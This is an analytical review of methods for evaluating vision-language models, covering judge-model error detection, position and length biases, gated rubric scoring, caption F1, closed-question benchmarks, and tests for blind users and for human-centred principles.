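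A benchmark score doesn't show which errors a judge misses. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* by adding errors to good answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions about images, then made copies of its answers with an error added, such as saying a book was on top of a table instead of under it, or describing a statue in a park that had none. People checked that each error was subtle but deserved a lower score.

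The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all strong models in early 2026. A judge scoring one reply at a time was counted as missing the error if it gave both versions the same score. A judge with a reference answer missed it if it gave the flawed version full marks, and a judge comparing the two versions missed it if it did not choose the original.

| Method | Errors missed, lowest to highest of the four judges |
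|---|---|
| Score one reply | 32–44% |
| Score one reply, with a general grading guide | 37–48% |
| Score one reply on several named qualities | 25–33% |
| Score one reply against a reference answer | 15–22% |
| Compare two replies | 13–23% |
| Compare two replies on several named qualities | 12–16% |

The failure rates above 50% in the abstract apply to judging generated images, a separate part of the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors when comparing replies. It had also written the answers and inserted the errors, which may have made the errors easier for it to recognize.

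Khan and colleagues recommend having judges compare replies because this method missed the fewest errors, but another of their results weakens that case. They also made harmless changes, such as rewording an answer, and judges comparing the two versions called them equal only 12–23% of the time, although they ought to have treated them as equal. A judge that nearly always names a winner will sometimes pick the right reply without having noticed the error. If half of those guesses are right, a miss rate of 12–23% means that the judge overlooked about 24–46% of the errors, almost the same range as for scoring one reply at a time. This assumes that the judge guesses evenly, but lucky guesses may explain much of comparison's apparent advantage.

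Scoring on several named qualities has a similar problem. The judge gives more scores, so there are more chances for one to change. The judges also changed their scores more often after harmless edits.

When scoring single replies, the judges sometimes described an error in their explanation but gave the same score anyway. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it generally made comparisons worse. Khan and colleagues advise adding human review where fine visual detail matters, which seems right given these results. Voters would probably miss many of the same errors, so a judge that overlooks them could still match the votes.

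### Position, length and a judge's own style

Model judges share some of the voters' biases and have others of their own. Position bias is the easiest to test. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges 309 questions, each showing two to four images from competing computer-vision methods and asking which was best in one respect, such as sharpness. The image that the source paper claimed was best counted as the right answer. Because the judges compared images and not written replies, the study is evidence about how they examine images and choose between them, and only indirectly about human preference for text.

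Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.6%, compared with 32.2% for chance. When Vu and colleagues rotated the options through every position, Gemini picked the same image each time on only 64.7% of questions. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, did so on 20.4%, not much more than the 13.8% expected from random choice. Both models' average accuracy hardly changed, so average accuracy can stay stable even when a model's choices depend on the order of the options.

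Showing each pair in both orders, as VisionArena-Bench does, stops one model from gaining an overall advantage from its position. It doesn't make individual verdicts more consistent, and it doubles the number of judgments needed. Vu and colleagues instead trained Gemma-4-E4B on questions with the options in every rotation. On a larger set of questions from papers not used in training, this raised accuracy from 50.4% to 61.0%, while training on a single order raised it by only two points. Averaging the untrained model's answers over all the rotations helped about as much as the training, but needed 2.8 times as many model calls.

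The same study raises doubt about whether judges assess the quality named in the question. When Vu and colleagues instead asked "Which output is better overall?", six judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy. The judges may have been choosing by overall impression in both cases. But the authors' favored image was nearly always from their own method and may also have looked best overall, so a judge that followed the original instruction could have given the same answers. The benchmark has no questions designed to separate these explanations, such as ones in which one image is sharper and another more complete.

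Length is harder to correct for because longer replies can be better. Lu and colleagues' results show a rank correlation of 0.72 between a model's average reply length and its WildVision-Bench score across 21 models. In Chou and colleagues' results, the correlation is only 0.15 across 16 models. Chou and colleagues prompt the judge to value concise replies, which may have lowered the correlation, but the two studies also tested different sets of models. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, wrote the second-longest replies of Chou and colleagues' 16 models and ranked 14th.

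*BaseReward* describes a more mechanical remedy for reward models, dividing the reward by the logarithm of the reply's length. Suppose a 100-word reply has a reward of 4.0 and a 400-word reply has 4.6. Dividing by the natural logarithm gives 0.87 and 0.77, so the shorter reply now scores higher. However, rewards can be negative. If both replies had a reward of −2, the results would be −0.43 and −0.33, and the longer reply would score higher, so a correction like this needs testing on poor replies as well as good ones.

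A judge may also favor its own replies, or those of models trained on them, as Li and colleagues found for text. The evidence for images is mixed. As judge on VisionArena-Bench, GPT-4o ranked itself first, 1.5 points ahead of a Gemini model that arena voters ranked higher than GPT-4o. But the lead was within the margin of error, and GPT-4o ranked the Gemini model first when the other anchor was used. On CapArena-Auto, GPT-4o preferred another model's captions to its own more often than not.

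Style can mislead a reward model even when no judge prefers its own writing. If the preferred replies in its training data mostly come from stronger models, the reward model can learn to recognize how those models write instead of what makes a reply good. *DT2IT-MRM* reduces this risk by usually drawing all the candidate replies to a question from one model. GPT-5.2, given the correct answer, then scores the replies first as a group and then separately, and the team keeps only the pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order. The correct answer matters most, because without it a judge that can't read a chart would have little besides style to base its scores on.

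## Rubrics, reweighted questions and tests for particular users

The experiment with deliberately flawed answers showed that judge models overlook fewer errors when they can check a reply against a correct answer. An open-ended question has no single correct answer, but a good reply contains many statements that are either true or false. Several newer tests therefore give the judge a list of facts to look for or count the reply's true statements. Another approach keeps closed-answer questions but chooses ones that resemble what people ask.

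### A list of checks for each image

A rubric is a list of true-or-false checks written for one image or question. *PerceptionRubrics* (June 2026) has 1,038 images and 10,718 checks, about ten for each image. Models describe the images, which include street scenes, documents, screenshots, charts, scientific diagrams, puzzles and artworks. The team used a model to select highly detailed images.

To write the checks, the team first needed a reliable description of each image. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's Seed 1.8) each wrote one, then compared all three descriptions with the image, ranked them and rewrote them, for up to two rounds. If the models couldn't agree on the best version, the team dropped the image. People checked the remaining descriptions, which average 770 words.

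Gemini 3 Pro then wrote two lists for each image. The "must-right" list has about four essential facts, worded generally enough that a reply can say "a car" and pass even if the description says "a Tesla Model 3". The "easy-wrong" list has about six details, based on mistakes that other models had made about the same image. For a photograph of a vegetable display, one must-right check is that the items are on shelves or racks. The easy-wrong checks include that there are four shelves, that the vegetable in the bottom-left corner is broccoli, and that the reply mentions no people.

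The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compares a model's description with the two lists without access to the image. This text-only task is much easier than those in which judges overlooked visual errors. A second judge, GPT-5.5, ranked three test models in the same order but scored them about six points higher.

However, any mistake in a list affects every model's score. Dropping the images on which the three models disagreed probably also removed some of the hardest ones. The method might also favor models related to those that wrote the descriptions, since Seed and Gemini models take the top four places. But Seed 1.8, which helped write the descriptions, scored only 54.3%.

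### What the gate does to the score

Most rubrics add up the checks that a reply passes. *PerceptionRubrics* instead uses the must-right list as a gate:

S = G × (e / k), where G = m₁ × m₂ × … × mⱼ

Each m is 1 if the reply passes that must-right check and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes G zero. The reply passes e of the k easy-wrong checks. The table shows three invented replies about an image with four essential facts and six details.

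| Reply | Essential facts right | Details right | Simple average | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.40 | 0 |

Gating puts B ahead of A. It also gives A the same score as C, although A passes more than twice as many checks.

The team tested 25 models. These are six of them.

| Model | Must-right checks passed | Images with all of them passed | Easy-wrong checks passed | Gated score |
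|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 95.6% | 82.9% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.5% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6% | 78.9% | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 78.2% | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 12.6% |

The team calls the difference between the first two columns a "reliability gap" and treats it as a systematic weakness of the models, but most of it comes from requiring a model to pass every check. If a model passes each check 95.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass all of about four checks 84% of the time, close to Seed's 82.9%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 25%, which is lower than its actual 32.3%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how many facts the team calls essential. With eight per image, Seed's expected pass rate would fall to about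 70%.

The breakdown by image type is more useful to someone choosing a model. Seed 2.0 Lite scored 79.2% on natural scenes but 59.1% on screenshots. GPT-5.4, ninth overall, did best on screenshots with 62.6%.

The perfect rank correlation between gated scores and Arena's vision leaderboard comes from only five models: GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-4o. The Pearson correlation is 0.916, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

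The team says that the gate improves agreement with people, but the perfect rank correlation isn't evidence of this, because a simple average of all the checks ranks the five models in the same order. The gate does change the order elsewhere: GPT-5.5 (78.4%) is just behind Kimi K2.6, Kimi K2.5 and Seed 1.8 (78.8% to 79.5%) by simple average, but beats all three by gated score. A better test would be to check which order voters agree with, though separating models this close would take many votes.

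### Whether people judge this way

The argument for the gate is that people don't average errors. If a reply gets one digit wrong in a financial table, the reader can't use the table, however good the rest is. This argument is convincing for a financial table but less so for a holiday photograph, where someone might happily accept a vivid description that gets one important thing wrong.

Votes also compare replies with each other, so a voter will often prefer one of two replies even when both get an essential fact wrong and score zero, as with the sudoku that both models misread.

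*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how strictly people judge. Six models described 196 short videos, and trained annotators either accepted each overall description or corrected it. They rejected 392 of 1,144 descriptions. About a third of the corrections changed fewer than six words, in descriptions that were typically about 85 words long. People can evidently reject a whole description over a small error, at least when told to fix every material mistake.

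But what the annotators rejected depended on how closely they read. They also checked each model's timeline of the video, one segment at a time. They recorded at least one error about the camera, such as describing a pan as movement by the subject, in 2.7% of the overall descriptions and 12.8% of the timelines. This is partly because the timeline had a separate field for the camera, so models made more claims about it that could be wrong. But annotators also recorded every other kind of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often in the timelines.

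Arena voters aren't told to fix mistakes and have no timeline, so the gate is probably stricter than most voters. The gate makes more sense as a standard for reliability than as a model of what people prefer. A direct test would be to show people pairs like replies A and B in the table above and record how often they choose B.

### Counting true statements

A rubric can also be too lenient, because it doesn't penalize a false statement that no check covers. A model could pass all ten checks and also describe a dog that isn't there. *Molmo2* addresses this by scoring captions with F1, which combines recall with precision. Precision falls with every statement that the human captions don't support.

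Suppose people's captions of a street scene contain 40 separate facts. One model makes 10 statements, of which 9 match, so its precision is 0.90, its recall is 9/40 or 0.225, and its F1 is 0.36. Another makes 30 statements, of which 21 match, so its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.525, and its F1 is 0.60. The second model has the higher F1 despite making nine unsupported statements. It may suit someone searching a video archive, but someone who has to rely on every sentence would be better off with the first model. Precision and recall are therefore more informative when reported separately than when combined into F1.

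The measure comes from *Molmo and PixMo*, where GPT-4o compared captions of still images with transcripts of people describing them aloud. The team acknowledged that GPT-4o makes mistakes and that the transcripts leave out some true facts, but used the score because improvements in F1 matched the team's own impression of caption quality. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Video Captioning* (2025), another benchmark, replaces the human captions with a verified list of key points for each video. Its recall is in effect an ungated rubric score, and its precision counts a true statement as wrong if the list omits it.

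How the statements are matched can greatly change a model's ranking. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) measured the precision of 14 models' captions in two ways. Qwen3.5-4B came last, with 0.313, when a program looked for overlapping words, but first, with 0.879, when Claude Haiku 4.5 split the captions into claims and checked each one. The second method is much closer to how a person would read a caption, and it leaves out claims that nobody can verify, such as that some graffiti recalls the 1980s. But it also marked a wooden beam as unsupported because the reference captions didn't mention one.

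Khedia and colleagues also found word overlap useless for telling good descriptions from bad. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected description, BLEU-4 scored the accepted one higher 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the videos and listed each description's defects, reached only 56%, partly because it also counted timeline errors.

For video, F1 is better at identifying weak models than at ranking strong ones. Its correlation with the votes in *Molmo2* was 0.84 across all 21 models, but only 0.45 among the twelve that people liked best. GPT-5 mini had the highest F1 (56.6) but came fourth in the votes, while Gemini 3 Pro came third with an F1 of only 36.0. Many of the votes were on questions other than captions, which explains some of the mismatch. Molmo2-8B scored 43.2, slightly above the voters' favorite, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Molmo2-8B was trained on the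 team's own video captions, which average 924 words, so it may have learned to mention what the team's annotators mention.

### Closed questions that match what people ask

*MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for closed answers. It proposes that closed-answer benchmarks mispredict votes mainly because their questions are about the wrong things, and less because the answers are short. If so, choosing better questions from existing benchmarks would be enough, without rubrics or judges of long replies.

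Ni and colleagues trained a model to find questions people had written on the web and used it to extract about two million. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these by the kind of input and output they needed. For each question about an image, a program searched a large pool of benchmark questions for the one with the most similar wording and added it, with its stored answer, to the new test, which has 2,000 image questions and a harder set of 1,000. A small language model compares each reply with the stored answer, which avoids marking a correct reply wrong for its phrasing.

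| Test | Correlation with WildVision-Arena | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-X, image questions | 0.981 | 0.963 |
| MixEval-X, harder set | 0.945 | 0.950 |

These figures are impressive for a test that requires no long replies. WildVision-Bench, which uses open-ended questions and a judge model, reached 0.94 with the arena that supplied its questions but only 0.80 with the other. MixEval-X's questions came from neither arena, and it did well with both. The comparison is inexact because the sets of models differ.

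The choice of models may also explain part of the result. Scores on the 2,000 questions range from 32.1% to 76.9%, and almost any reasonable test can separate models that far apart. At the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.3 percentage points, or about six questions. It is also unclear how much the matching helped. Drawing 2,000 questions at random from the same pool would show whether the correlation falls without it.

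A more basic objection is that matching by wording can preserve a question's topic but not the kind of answer it needs. A web user's request for a funny caption might be matched to a benchmark question about what is in the picture. The Molmo version fine-tuned only on academic datasets lost far more votes than its accuracy suggested because its answers were terse. Changing the mix of short-answer questions would probably miss most of that difference too.

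MixEval-X shows that scores on questions with stored answers could predict how voters ranked the models of 2024, most of which came from developers who trained for both accuracy and conversation. It doesn't show that these scores measure what voters liked. For tasks with no stored answers, such as generating images, Ni and colleagues paid hundreds of people to compare the results.

### Following instructions

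Instruction following is one of the easier open-ended qualities to check because the user's request supplies the rubric. For *MIA-Bench*, Qian, Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 requests about images and divided each into parts worth ten points in total. The parts cover requirements such as length, grammar, genre, viewpoint and what to mention. GPT-4o scores each part separately.

One photograph shows a man playing a guitar beside a dog. The model must imagine being the dog, list two objects the dog can see without moving its head, use bullet points and stay within 20 words. Taking the dog's viewpoint is worth four points, and the other three parts are worth two each.

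| Model | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Listed a car that the dog couldn't see | 8 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | Named three objects | 8 |
| XComposer2 | Didn't use bullet points | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | None | 10 |

Three different faults lead to the same total score. If failing the criterion on the dog's viewpoint meant a score of zero, GPT-4o would get zero, since it made the only mistake about the picture. The scores for the separate parts are more useful to a developer than the total. A program could check the word limit and bullet points more reliably than a judge model.

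Accuracy only partly predicted how well models followed instructions. Among six leading models, InternVL-Chat-V1.5 ranked second on average across six other benchmarks but fifth on MIA-Bench, while Claude 3 Opus tied for last on the other benchmarks and came third on MIA-Bench. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.52, but six models are too few to estimate it precisely. GPT-4o came first while acting as judge, so it may have favored its own answers, but it also beat Claude 3 Opus when Claude was the judge.

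Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model on 5,000 examples of detailed instructions. Its MIA-Bench score rose from 69.2 to 78.9, while its score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended replies, fell from 85.8 to 83.4. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions more precisely without getting better at general conversation, so precise instruction-following should be scored separately.

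### Guidance for blind and low-vision people

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) asked six blind or low-vision people to judge models' descriptions of street scenes, whereas CapArena had annotators imagine a person with impaired sight. The models wrote each description in response to a request for help getting around. Participants rated how frightening, actionable, sufficient and concise each description was, as well as its overall quality.

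The participants found the descriptions safe and usable, but they preferred a short overview followed by specific details to loose paragraphs. They also wanted directions, and distances in meters or steps, instead of the general warnings to watch out for cars that GPT-4o mini often added. In a second round, they preferred versions that a person had edited, without knowing which ones those were. They disagreed about how much detail to include.

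Some of these preferences would be hard to guess from arena votes. A general warning might seem considerate to a sighted voter, but it doesn't tell a blind pedestrian where the car is. The preference for exact distances also makes accuracy more important, because "three steps to the curb" is more dangerous than "a curb ahead" if the number is wrong.

Kim and colleagues thought collecting thousands of ratings from blind people would be impractical and potentially unsafe, so they had 25 sighted annotators score further descriptions on seven qualities: accuracy of direction, accuracy of distance, safety, hallucination, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. The first four replace the blind participants' ratings of fear and actionability, which sighted people can't give for them.

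Using sighted raters to judge what blind participants said they need is sensible for facts. A sighted person can see whether the curb is on the left, and the participants had already said that they need to know. It works less well for conciseness and sufficiency, because the participants disagreed about these and an average of sighted ratings hides that. Six people are also too few to represent users who differ in how much they can see, whether they use a cane or a dog, and how well they know the street. The study is good evidence that these users' needs differ from what general tests reward, but weaker evidence of exactly what they prefer.

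### Seven scores instead of one

A test can serve users with different needs by publishing several scores and letting readers decide which matter. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) ranks 15 models on seven principles, using about 32,000 questions based on some 1,500 news photographs. The principles come from regulations and official guidance on AI, so the test measures what experts think matters rather than what users choose.

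| Model | Fairness | Ethics | Understanding | Reasoning | Languages | Empathy | Robustness | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 6.7 |

Raza and colleagues rank GPT-4o first overall and Gemini second, although their average ranks are equal. The rankings on individual criteria are more helpful than the overall ranking. For example, someone who needs to process blurry photographs would have reason to avoid Phi-4, which is third overall but 14th for robustness.

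Separate scores can also show that a reply is good in one way and bad in another. If a model declines to guess a personal attribute such as someone's race or occupation, HumaniBench counts the answer as wrong for accuracy but doesn't penalize it for bias. With a single score, that caution would have to count as either a success or a failure.

Each column still depends on how the team defined it. Robustness, for example, is a model's accuracy on distorted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. GPT-4o fell from 65.9% on clean images to 40.8% on distorted ones, a ratio of 62%, while Llama 3.2 11B fell from 62.2% to 40.3%, a ratio of 65%. Llama therefore counts as more robust, even though GPT-4o got slightly more of the distorted images right. The published ranks don't fully match these figures, since Qwen2.5-7B has the second-highest ratio but ranks seventh.

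A model judge scores empathy and several other qualities. Raza and colleagues gave it expert-annotated examples, but they acknowledge that they don't report how often it agrees with people. GPT-4o ranked first for empathy because this judge gave its captions the highest scores, and the people in the photographs may or may not agree.
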